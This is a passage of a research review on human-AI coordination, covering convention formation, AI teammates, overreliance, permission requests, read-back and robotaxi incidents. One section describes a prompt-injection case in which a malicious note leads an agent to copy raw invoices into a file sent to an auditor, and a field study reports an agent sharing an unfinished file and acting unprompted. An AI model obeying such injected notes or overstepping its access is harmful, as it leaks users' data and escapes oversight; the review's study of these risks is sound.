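Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used examples of human dialogue to teach models to shorten repeated references. Their method is a form of *post-training*, meaning further training of a finished model. They used software to search 2,000 television scripts for places where characters mention the same thing more than once. In one script, "the Seattle Christmas parade" later becomes "the parade".

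They turned these examples into about 21,000 pairs of a better and a worse line. In roughly half, the better line uses the short name for a later mention, and the worse one repeats the full name. In the rest, the better line uses the full name for a first mention, and the worse one uses the short name. These teach the model not to use shorthand before its partner can understand it. The model also learns to write a special marker before each repeated mention, which helps it distinguish repeated mentions from first ones.

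Hua and colleagues tested the method in a reference game with words instead of pictures. The speaker describes an item such as a dustpan, without naming it, so that a listener can pick it out from four similar items. Over six repetitions, messages from a trained Gemma model shrank from 42 characters to 31, and those from a trained Llama model from 48 to 42. Without the training, neither model became more efficient. Human speakers' messages shrank to 17 characters.

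The effect carried over to a more practical task, answering questions about public services such as motor vehicle registration. The trained Gemma used a shorter name than the original model in 121 of 481 cases and a longer one in 45, and most of the rest were ties. Training hardly changed the models' scores on a test of general ability.

No person played with the trained models in these tests. GPT-4o-mini was the listener in the word game, and GPT-4o judged the answers about public services. People played only in comparison games, 200 with a human speaker and a GPT listener and 49 pilot games with two people. Human speakers did about as well with either kind of listener, which supports using a model in place of a human listener. But this result doesn't show that people would find the trained models easier to work with.

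The human data used for comparison is also selective. Hua and colleagues left out 35.5% of the human speakers, who kept changing their descriptions, because some had apparently thought the rules required it. Vaduguru and colleagues found human speakers who never settled on short, stable names, and listeners took longer to respond to these speakers. The usual account of human conventions therefore describes people who form them well, but a model will also interact with people who don't.

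Neither training method teaches a model what to do when a convention fails. The television examples teach a model to shorten a name when it is repeated, whether or not the listener has understood it. Hua and colleagues note that a speaker should sometimes return to a longer description when the listener seems confused.

### From pairs to groups

In a group, a model's choice of words can also affect how people talk to each other. *AI's Social Forcefield* (2024) argues that using the same names for things helps a group keep a shared focus, and that an AI member's language can influence this process. Zeng, Paige and colleagues cite an experiment with GPT-4.1 in which people adopted the model's expressions more often than the model adopted theirs.

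Nia Nixon and colleagues studied how a language model affects the people around it in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). Graffius (2026) describes the experiment and its limits in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. The experiment compared 16 teams of two students and a model to 17 teams of three students. Each team discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text chat for 18 minutes. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, played a teammate called Clever Lamarr.

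The model talked more than anyone else but added the least new information. Its messages followed most closely from its own earlier ones. Compared with students in all-human teams, students in teams with the model responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The more the model dominated the chat, the less valued the students felt. These effects appeared early in the session.

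Part of the drop in responsiveness may come from the size of the human group, since a student had only one other student to respond to in a mixed team, compared with two in an all-human team. Nixon and colleagues calculated their measures per student to reduce this problem, but Graffius argues that it remains. Adding teams of two students with no model would show how much the model itself contributes to the drop. The experiment also didn't vary how much the model talked, so it can't show that talking less would have made the students feel more valued.

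*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, followed 17 student teams that worked with a Gemini 2.5 Flash teammate once a week for five weeks. The software limited the model to about 30% of turns, slightly more than an equal share in a team of three students and a model. In nine teams the model challenged quick agreement, and in eight it invited quieter members to speak.

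Students used more social language with the supportive model from the first session. They rated it less helpful than the challenging one in every session. Teams with the supportive model at first rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did, but by the end they rated it higher. A one-session trial would have favoured the challenging model on both ratings.

The reversal rests on only 17 teams and a three-question scale with modest reliability. Nixon and colleagues also revised both versions of the model after the first session, which may have helped one role more than the other. Because every team had a model, the study can't show whether limiting its turns reduced the negative social effect seen in the earlier experiment.

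## Experiments on how high stakes change human-agent teamwork

In theory, an agent should need more confidence before relying on a convention when failure would have worse consequences. People might likewise check an AI's work more carefully. Few experiments have tested this, and most of the evidence concerns advice, where the AI suggests an answer and the person decides whether to accept it.

### An invented disease

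In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) recruited people online to diagnose a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures built from blocks. A creature has the disease if its X-ray shows at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, then saw the same 40 in a different order with an AI's suggestions. The AI was right about 28 of the 40.

After excluding seven people for low engagement and one because of corrupted data, Johnson analysed 52 participants in two groups.

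| | Low stakes (24 people) | Raised stakes (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Promised bonus** | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| **Accuracy needed for the full bonus** | 75% | 90% |
| **Accuracy at which the bonus runs out** | 60% | 75% |
| **Description of the disease** | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment |
| **Warning on the screen** | No | Yes |

Everyone received £4.50 in the end. Johnson had predicted that raised stakes would make people slower, more accurate, less trusting of the AI and less likely to follow it when it was wrong (*overreliance*). They took longer with the AI's support (d = 0.44, a small to medium difference), but their accuracy was no better, their trust ratings were similar, and they followed wrong advice more often (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect).

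The statistical evidence for both differences is weak. With 52 people, an r of 0.27 is right at the usual threshold for significance. Johnson also reports the time difference as significant, but a d of 0.44 between groups of this size would normally give a p-value of about 0.12.

When participants had answered correctly on their own and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time under low stakes and 33% under raised stakes (p = 0.054). When they had been wrong and the AI was right, the median participant switched to the right answer 61% of the time under low stakes and 67% under raised stakes, with no clear difference between the two (p = 0.51).

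Johnson also examined whether people who took longer made better use of the advice. Under low stakes, each standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds of keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong (odds ratio 3.09). Raised stakes multiplied that ratio by 0.32, bringing it to about 1. Johnson says people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but from these figures, extra time seems only to have stopped helping.

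The bonus, the accuracy target and the description of the disease all changed together, so it is hard to say what caused the difference. Someone who always followed the AI would have been 70% accurate, enough to earn two-thirds of the low-stakes bonus but none of the larger one. The raised-stakes group therefore had more reason to overrule the AI, yet seems to have done so less. The 90% target may have made people doubt their own judgement. The median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups, so it is also unclear how much higher the stakes felt to the raised-stakes group.

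### Whether people can check the advice

Higher stakes, by contrast, made people less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions in an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. The researchers, who had predicted this result, asked 114 people to find the exit from mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

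The results may conflict because people can check a maze answer by tracing the path to see whether it crosses a wall. In a small exploratory test, Vasconcelos and colleagues used blue to mark the part of the AI's path after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed the wrong answer. The X-rays were more ambiguous, so a longer look might only have made people less sure of themselves. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may then defer to the AI, perhaps because this spreads the responsibility.

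If this is right, higher stakes make people try harder, but the effort helps only if it can reveal the AI's mistakes. The two experiments can't establish this because they differ in other ways. For example, the maze solvers experienced both levels of pay, while each of Johnson's participants knew only one. A better test would vary the stakes and the difficulty of checking within the same task.

Relying on advice is also only one part of coordination. Johnson's AI gave the same suggestion whatever the person did, so neither had to predict the other's next move. The experiment can't show whether people under pressure fall back on their own conventions, give clearer signals or leave more room for a partner's mistakes. An experiment on these questions would keep the task and the partner the same and vary only the consequences of a failure, such as a collision between a person and a robot. Such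 experiments are scarce in driving, in robotics and with language-model agents that can delete files or send messages.

### When an agent should ask for help

An agent that might make a costly mistake can hand the decision to someone more capable. Suppose it would fail at a step with probability p, the expert would fail with probability e, a failure costs H and asking costs c. Asking is worthwhile on average when

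(p − e)H > c.

If p is 2%, e is 1% and the loss from asking is 1, the agent should ask only when the loss from a failure would exceed 100. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level will therefore ask too often at harmless steps and too rarely at dangerous ones. Asking also doesn't help when the person is no more reliable than the agent.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark for a version of this problem called *Learning to Yield and Request Control*. At each step, either a novice agent or an expert controls the game character or robot. The novice has mastered its training tasks but now faces unfamiliar ones, such as larger mazes, and has never worked with the expert. Each step the expert takes reduces the reward by a fraction α of the average reward per step. At α = 1, a novice that hands over the whole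 task earns about zero reward.

The designers have to choose a rule for handing over before the expert is available. Danesh and colleagues' solution is a rehearsal in which a poorly trained agent plays the novice and the properly trained novice plays the expert. They tested 23 methods in 19 environments, including these:

- **Random.** The agent hands over with a fixed probability at each step, chosen in the rehearsal.
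- **Confidence.** The agent hands over when its neural network has no strong preference for one action.
- **Novelty.** The agent hands over when the situation looks unlike its training.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and random handovers beat more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence-based handovers did significantly better than novelty-based ones in ten. The rehearsal was useful, since methods that relied on it came first in 14.

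Danesh and colleagues also trained a handover policy on the test tasks with the real expert, to see how much better an agent could do. In ten environments, considering these more flexible policies improved results substantially, which suggests that the simpler rules, such as a single confidence threshold, were the main limitation. The trained policies usually did better when given the task itself rather than only signals from inside the novice's network, so an agent that has learned to work alone may not produce a reliable signal of when it needs help.

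The benchmark provides little evidence about high stakes. The penalty for asking an expert is fixed within each test, and Danesh and colleagues did not separately vary the harm from a mistake. The experts are also programs, which don't get tired or start approving requests without reading them.

### Choosing when to check

An agent can also pause so that a person can check its work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that schedules these pauses to save time. For each possible next checkpoint, the program adds the time to confirm the work to the expected time to find and fix a mistake and redo later steps. It chooses the schedule with the lowest total. In one example, an agent has success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% on five steps. Once a person has confirmed step 1, the program schedules further checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

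Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 people who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and Overcooked. Compared with one check at the end, scheduled checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the scheduled checks.

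The agent made a mistake in every run used for this comparison, so the saving would be smaller with an agent that often finishes without one. The model also treats a mistake as lost time. That makes sense for a shopping basket, but an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting the only copy of a file, has to be checked beforehand. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems, but they did not test this.

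### Approval by habit

Many language-model agents ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

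Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic sells the agent and was explaining why it had made the automated check the default. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a dangerous command could not harm their own projects, so they might have been less careful than usual. But other evidence suggests that habitual approval is common outside experiments too. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling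 files involved users who had turned on automatic approval.

Some requests are also hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, and the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

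They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and tested four ways of presenting them.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| **Exact details of the action** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| **Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
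| **The same facts, organised around the consequence** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The two fuller versions also took much more effort to use than the short description.

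Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The requests were different, but how often unsafe ones appeared may also matter. Seeing six unsafe requests among 12 gives people a reason to stay alert, while someone who sees one among dozens of harmless requests learns to click "approve".

### Read-back and fixed vocabulary

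Pilots and air traffic controllers have long had to confirm instructions under high stakes. In a *read-back*, the pilot repeats the controller's instruction so that the controller can catch any misunderstanding. A simple "yes" would not show what the pilot heard.

*An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) examined 48 hours of recordings from eight US facilities. Pilots fully read back only 60% of messages. About 1% of read-backs contained an error, and controllers left 40% of those errors uncorrected. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) describes work on software to catch the errors that controllers leave uncorrected, which are one cause of aircraft entering runways when they should not.

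Long messages make read-back less reliable. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, analysed 51 hours of recordings and found more errors once a message covered two or more topics, such as altitude and speed. They recommended a maximum of three topics per message and advised controllers not to accept slang. For example, some pilots read back the radio frequency 119.0 as "nineteen zip", which another pilot might not understand, especially one less fluent in aviation English.

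These studies analysed routine radio traffic and did not compare it with flights that used no read-back or fixed vocabulary. They show where errors get through, but not how many accidents the procedures prevent. The limits on message length and slang are sensible advice based on the errors found, but the researchers did not test them.

In medicine, read-back is part of *closed-loop communication*, in which the receiver repeats an order and the sender confirms it. El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues (2017), in *Closed loop communication improves task completion in pediatric trauma resuscitation*, examined 387 orders given while teams treated injured children. At any given moment, an unfinished order was 3.6 times as likely to be completed if the team had closed the loop. Repeating an order takes a few seconds but may save time overall. However, the researchers did not assign which orders would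 use closed-loop communication, so teams may have used it more often for orders that were easier to carry out. The result is also about speed and doesn't show whether closing the loop reduces mistakes.

None of this evidence involves AI agents, so using read-back with them is still design advice. A useful read-back would state the effect of an action as well as the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Repeating that command word for word would confirm that the agent had copied it correctly, but the person still wouldn't know what they were approving.

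An agent can also read back a whole plan before starting. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, though plans may also contain more that needs changing. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that every later step will be safe, particularly if the agent encounters a malicious note.

### How much checking is worthwhile

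The results from Hossain and colleagues give a rough idea of the trade-offs of careful review. Compared with the short description, the version organised around the consequence took about 17 seconds longer and reduced unsafe approvals by 31 percentage points, but it also led people to refuse about 6% more of the legitimate requests. The table shows how much extra time and how many extra refusals of legitimate requests it would take to prevent one unsafe approval if these differences held at other rates of unsafe requests.

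| Unsafe requests | Extra review time | Extra legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10** | 9 minutes | 2 |
| **1 in 1,000** | 15 hours | 189 |

It is reasonable to spend fifteen hours to prevent the loss of a hospital's records, but not the loss of a temporary file. The actual time needed at the lower rate is probably longer, because people are less attentive when almost every request is safe.

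This is a good argument for saving careful review for the few steps where a mistake would do serious or permanent harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that screening actions by risk was the only approach that promised both strong security and few interruptions, but that no product had adopted it. Anthropic's automated check, which became the default a few months later, similarly targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in active use.

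Someone still has to decide which steps qualify. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* surveyed 92 healthcare providers and found that choosing what to read back was one of the main difficulties. An agent's designers also have to account for harmless-looking steps that can complete a dangerous sequence, as with the auditor's file. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions automatically, the share of runs in which one agent caused unsafe effects fell from 43% to 5%.

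No experiment has tested whether people review more carefully when an agent interrupts them only for high-stakes steps. Fewer interruptions should leave people more attentive, but Johnson's results suggest that warning them about the stakes won't be enough if they can't tell whether the agent is right.

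## Field observation: agents in workplaces and on roads

Most partners in laboratory studies spend an hour or less together and lose only points or a small bonus when they fail to coordinate. In the field, agents join groups that already have their own conventions, and a misunderstanding can waste a team's morning or endanger a child.

### An AI teammate in a technology company

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent, called Team Agent, had its own account and took part in group chats, shared documents and bug trackers. People could ask it for help, but it could also act unprompted, for example by scheduling a meeting when a chat seemed to call for one. These teams were doing their ordinary jobs, unlike the student teams that Nixon and colleagues followed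 for five weeks.

In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. They deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, who had used it for between a week and five months. Some members of the research team had built Team Agent. A separate group from the same company ran the interviews and did not show the developers the raw data.

The interviews describe several unwritten rules that Team Agent broke.

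| Unwritten rule | What Team Agent did |
|---|---|
| **Old notes and drafts are not current policy** | Quoted outdated notes as fact, and left so many comments about differences between documents that developers lost part of a morning |
| **Being able to open a file does not mean being free to share it** | Posted a link to an unfinished poster that its author wasn't ready to show |
| **Senior managers don't handle routine bugs** | Tagged a vice president in 16 bug reports |
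| **A lively debate is not a quarrel** | Interrupted to suggest a meeting, which someone then had to turn down |
| **An emoji reaction means that someone has seen or dealt with a message** | Added reactions that left people wondering what they meant |

The emoji rule is the clearest example of a convention, because a reaction has this meaning only while everyone uses it the same way. One participant described a "bystander effect" when Team Agent replied to requests for help. Colleagues saw activity in the thread, assumed someone was dealing with the problem and said nothing. If nine in ten replies from colleagues lead to help, but the agent writes half of all replies and never helps, then a reply leads to help only 45% of the time. People who still take a reply to mean that someone is helping will leave many requests unanswered. Qadri and colleagues recommend marking an agent's actions in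 chat so that people can tell them apart from a colleague's.

Team Agent did better when it could follow a rule without understanding what people meant. In a channel with 1,500 members, it suggested that two people dominating the conversation move to a side thread, and a participant thought it handled this well. It also found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the author's technical lead then approved the document.

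### How the teams adjusted

People did much of the adapting. Some moved discussions about hiring to chats that the agent couldn't see. One participant felt pressure to sound positive all the time after the agent began sending people private messages about their tone. Another suspected that their team now used its group chat less. Other teams narrowed the agent's role. One treated it like a new employee and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes.

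Participants disagreed about how the agent should behave. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, and a member trusted it more because it was friendly. Others found the same friendliness fake or unsettling. Some people wanted the agent to challenge them, while others disliked software telling them what to do. No single set of manners would have suited every team, and one participant suggested a company-wide code of conduct for agents that each team could add its own rules to.

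Fixed rules can also prevent useful behavior. To protect privacy, Team Agent's developers kept one-to-one conversations out of its memory for group chats. A good project manager often uses what someone has said privately to guide a group discussion without repeating it, but Team Agent could no longer do that.

Participants expected the agent to earn its freedom to act, as a junior colleague would, but it had wide freedom from the start. One person began ignoring it after early mistakes, and another felt obliged to watch everything it did. The agent was hard to judge because its abilities were uneven. It could find bugs using methods no person would have tried, yet still misread an ordinary conversation. When one participant asked it to respond less often, it agreed, but she couldn't see whether anything in its memory had changed.

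Responsibility became less clear too. One participant compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. Team administrators could control whom the agent messaged privately, but another participant didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to receive its messages.

These accounts show how the problems arose but not how common they were, because the researchers chose participants for their range of opinions and had no comparison teams without the agent. The study also relied on what participants remembered, although the deployment's records of more than 41,000 conversational turns could show whether people really answered fewer requests for help.

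### More assertive robotaxis

Robotaxis have to coordinate with strangers who never agreed to work with them. Traffic law partly determines who goes when, and drivers settle the rest with waves, eye contact and small movements of the car. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this social side of driving was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis.

Robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo were once known for letting others go first at four-way stops. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes ahead of a Waymo even when it reached the stop sign first, because she knows it will stop.

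Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymo had made its cars more "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told her that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary for expanding in San Francisco. Bindley also described a Waymo that set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. A regular passenger was pleased that the cars no longer got stuck downtown. But a pedestrian was startled when one accelerated as soon as he had crossed in front of it, and police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn.

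Some assertiveness is a reasonable response to drivers who push in, since a car that always yields encourages them to continue. The transition to more assertive cars is dangerous because Waymo can update its whole fleet in about two weeks, while other drivers learn about the change one encounter at a time. The driver in Austin is safe only as long as the cars keep stopping for her, and she can't see which software a car is running. A laboratory trial with a fixed agent and a new partner would miss this cycle of people adapting to the agent and the company changing it in response.

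It is hard to tell from crash records whether mistaken expectations cause collisions. In February 2026, according to a crash report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a Waymo waiting to turn left moved forward on a green light and then stopped for oncoming traffic. The car behind had also stopped, but then drove into the Waymo. Its driver may have expected the Waymo to keep going, or may not have been looking.

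### When custom and law conflict

Ludwick gave Bindley an example of two traffic rules that conflict. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic. When a delivery truck blocks the lane, people usually cross the line to get around it, and Waymo's cars can now do the same, though they may not do so reliably. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van, apparently because of a double solid line, but one video can't show how often this happens.

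Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, made its cars follow the written traffic rules more closely. It listed 62 occasions between August and December 2025 when its cars had unnecessarily crossed a lane line near an intersection, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). None of the crossings caused a collision, and some were clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. TechCrunch describes a related case in which a car stopped in a crosswalk to keep an intersection clear. Zoox told Reuters that such manoeuvres, "while common for human drivers, didn't meet our standards", and it updated the software in all 332 vehicles.

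The argument for following custom is that other drivers expect it. A car that waits behind a parked truck may surprise the driver behind it, and it delays everyone in the queue. Legislators also can't foresee every situation, so someone has to decide what to do when two rules conflict.

Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* argues for following the law. It suggests that Waymo's good safety record probably comes from caution and deference, and objects to one company developing its own interpretation of traffic rules. Customary driving also includes bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs. A San Francisco resident told Bindley that she does this when it is safe but doesn't entirely trust a robotaxi to judge the risk. A bad rule in Waymo's software could affect thousands of cars, far more than one driver's mistake at an intersection would.

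The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with waiting. Going round a parked truck slowly, with a clear view of an empty lane, risks little and frees the road. But it would be better for regulators to define exceptions like this publicly than for each company to choose its own, because other road users could then know what to expect.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. Waiting takes a few seconds and driving on could kill a child, so the case for following this law is clear. But a feature meant as a courtesy led Waymo's cars to break it.

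In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reports that its software already had features to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The new predictions sometimes triggered those features at the wrong time, so that a car that had stopped for a school bus calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

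In November 2025, Waymo changed its software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. NPR (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes, including one in which a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because Waymo counted citations it had traced to this fault.

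Other road users could do little to adapt here, since children rely on drivers to stop. The fix may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

### When the usual signals disappear

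On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from the company before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The Drive's *Waymos Just Gave Up* quotes a passenger who got out and walked, and who thought the steady flow of pedestrians had confused his car.

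Asking for help is often safe for a single car on a quiet street. In a blackout, many cars need help for the same reason at the same time, so each waits longer and blocks more traffic. A rule for when to ask must therefore account for how many other cars are likely to be asking. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also said it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles, so they are doing some of the adapting too.

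Cars from the same company can get in each other's way too. According to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, two empty Waymos touched at low speed while turning round on a crowded dead-end street. A third blocked a man trying to leave a garage, and Waymo's staff had to drive the first two back to the depot. Language models rarely failed in Narrow Tunnel, the simulated task of passing through a one-lane section, but that task had no parked cars or impatient neighbours.

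Police officers sometimes replace the normal rules of the road. In a *traffic break*, patrol cars weave slowly across a freeway with their lights on to hold back the vehicles behind them. Hogan found this confusing the first time but slowed down and stayed behind the police. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how a Waymo on Interstate 280 instead edged towards a gap on 6 November 2026 until officers closed it. A driver who has never seen a traffic break can still take a cue from the rows of stopped cars.

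California barred Waymo from the state's freeways that month because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Staying off freeways prevents further incidents but doesn't improve the cars' ability to recognise closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

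A second recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume the officer was still there and the instruction still applied. Waymo finished updating its software to address this problem on 6 November.

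### Incidents without a comparison group

Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles, up to June 2026. That is strong evidence about injuries, but it leaves out most coordination failures, because a car that blocks a street usually injures nobody. The total also combines many versions of the software, so it can't show whether more assertive driving made the cars safer or more dangerous.

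The available counts often lack a figure needed to interpret them. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the power cut but didn't say how many stalled. Before the school-bus recall, the company's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the recall report doesn't give that rate. Regulators have limited ways to fill these gaps. In its investigation of the school-bus incidents, NHTSA asked Waymo for other cases the company knew about, so the results depend partly on Waymo's own records.

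Videos are evidence that a company doesn't control, but people share them because something unusual happened. The video of the traffic break has more than 3.3 million views, but few people would film a Waymo that waited behind the police.

Companies could produce much better evidence from the staged software releases they already use. Waymo installed the school-bus fix in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025, so for several days some of its cars had the fix and others did not. Comparing the share of stopped school buses that each group passed would help separate the effect of the fix from the effects of changes in routes or school timetables. An employer could similarly introduce an AI teammate to randomly chosen teams first, then compare how quickly people on teams with and without it answered requests for help.

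## Testing mixed teams before deployment

A staged release can show how an agent affects people only once some of them depend on it. Before then, designers can test the agent with other machines, models of human players, simulated users and finally people. Trials become more expensive roughly in that order, and more likely to reveal problems that only a person would cause or notice.

### Cross-play

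Cross-play requires neither people nor records of human play. Suppose one training run produces policies π₁ and π₂ for the two roles in a game, and another run produces ρ₁ and ρ₂. Their cross-play score is

½ [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)],

where J is again a pair's average score. Testing both combinations matters when the roles differ. In Cat and Dog, an agent might be easy to understand as Alice and still misread everyone else as Bob.

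Ideally, several teams would each write a program from a description of the training method. Wolski and colleagues imitated this with their variants of the code for Other-Play, and agents did about as well with partners from other variants as with partners from their own. Their result supports the usual shortcut of running one program several times, but only for Yokai and Other-Play with the IPPO learning algorithm. Off-belief learning might be more sensitive to coding details, because each level builds on the one below and small errors can accumulate.

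Even the shortcut takes a lot of computing. Each run took up to nine hours on a graphics processor, so the study's 176 runs took up to 66 days of processor time. Using fewer runs would save money but could hide problems. In one version of the code, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents, and a test with only two runs could easily have missed them. When all eight agents play each other, 18 of the 28 pairings include at least one of the weak three, so a few bad runs can drag down the average. The whole table of scores is therefore worth checking along with the average.

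Cross-play can't reveal a habit that every run shares. Adding partners trained by other methods helps only if some of them behave like people.

### Human proxies

A human proxy brings human conventions into a test without the expense of recruiting people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built four proxies for a public test in Hanabi, two for games with two players and two for games with three. They started from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on Hanab.live, whose players draw on a shared collection of strategies called the H-Group conventions. They built each proxy in two stages:

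1. They trained a clone to predict a person's next move from the game so far.
2. They continued training the clone in self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour.

The second stage minimises

(1 − λ) × (self-play loss) + λ × D(clone, proxy),

where D measures how much the proxy's move probabilities differ from the clone's, and λ sets how strongly the program holds the two together. Without this stage, the clones fell apart in situations that their training games had not covered. The three-player clones lost all their lives in 71% of games with copies of themselves, compared with 0.3% for the finished proxies.

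Dizdarević and colleagues then checked that the proxies still played like people. The proxies did well when paired with the clones. The two-player proxies each predicted 63% of human moves in games held back from training, 3 and 8 percentage points less than their respective clones. They gave hints in 45% and 48% of the turns when a hint was possible, compared with 47% for people.

These checks are encouraging but fairly weak. Each proxy began as a copy of a clone, so it would be expected to play well with that clone. A proxy could also hint as often as people do but use hints to mean something different. A clone can lose conventions that were in its training data, and its proxy would then lack them too. Dizdarević and colleagues say the real validation will be games between the proxies and people, which they had not yet run.

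To stop teams from tuning their agents to the proxies, the organisers keep the proxies on their own server. A team registers its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. It can train its agents on 3,079 human games that the organisers released. The table shows the first results. A game scores 0 if the players lose all their lives.

| Agent | Two players, average | Two players, median | Three players, average |
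|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 21.04 | 22 | Not tested |
| **Best response to a clone** | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| **Other-Play** | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
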